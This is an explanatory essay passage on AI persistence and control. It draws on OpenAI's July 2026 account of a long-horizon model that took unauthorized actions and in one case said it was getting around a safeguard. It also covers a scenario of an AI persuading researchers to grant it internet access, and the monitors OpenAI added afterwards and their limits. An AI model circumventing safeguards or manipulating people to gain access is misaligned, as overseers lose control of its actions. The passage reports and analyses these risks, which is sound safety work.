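A developer can't easily take back a result once people have seen it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, in which the same OpenAI model found a better training schedule. OpenAI quickly closed the model's entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

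A system might also use people to obtain more affordances. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system that can act only by talking to researchers through a terminal, and that persuades them to give it internet access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises a similar concern about users who don't understand what they are granting. It is hard to persuade anyone with a sequence of tactics, but a Lean file offers more opportunity because it can contain comments in ordinary language. A developer could withhold those comments and pass on only the exported proof.

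### OpenAI's account of July 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, is mainly about what happened when OpenAI staff used the unit distance model for other work. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. On some tasks, the model took unauthorized actions, in at least one case while stating that it was getting around a safeguard. OpenAI then paused internal access.

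OpenAI explains that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI also found that its models' recall of their instructions got worse during long runs. Its existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

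Forgetting may explain some of the behavior, but it can't explain the case in which the model described a safeguard as an obstacle to get around, because the model had not forgotten the safeguard.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it and alert the user, and it made long runs easier for users to inspect.

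OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no success rates, and it tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure it had designed them to catch. The replays also varied, so the model didn't always attempt the same action again. OpenAI still had work to do after the changes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a later OpenAI statement, says that an incident involving Hugging Face added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

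The case shows that one model can both settle a famous mathematical problem and persist at tasks outside mathematics, including in ways its developer doesn't want. Both abilities may depend on the same habit. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, writes that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches that a person might dismiss as not worth the time.

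But the case doesn't show that training on proofs made the model persistent. It was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks. That training could have made it persistent at everything, and so led separately to the proof and the unauthorized actions.

Proof training could plausibly contribute to this behavior. When Lean rejects a tactic, the right response is nearly always to try another one, and a prover that gave up easily would prove very little. But when a computer system refuses a request, it may be because someone doesn't want the model to do it. A model that had practiced only in Lean would never have needed to tell a failed attempt from a prohibition. Whether it would then treat prohibitions as failed attempts is an open question that can't be answered from OpenAI's account.

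The same model, however persistent, would have been far less able to take unauthorized actions in a search that accepted only tactics. It only had to output text to produce the unit distance proof, but the other tasks gave it more to act on.
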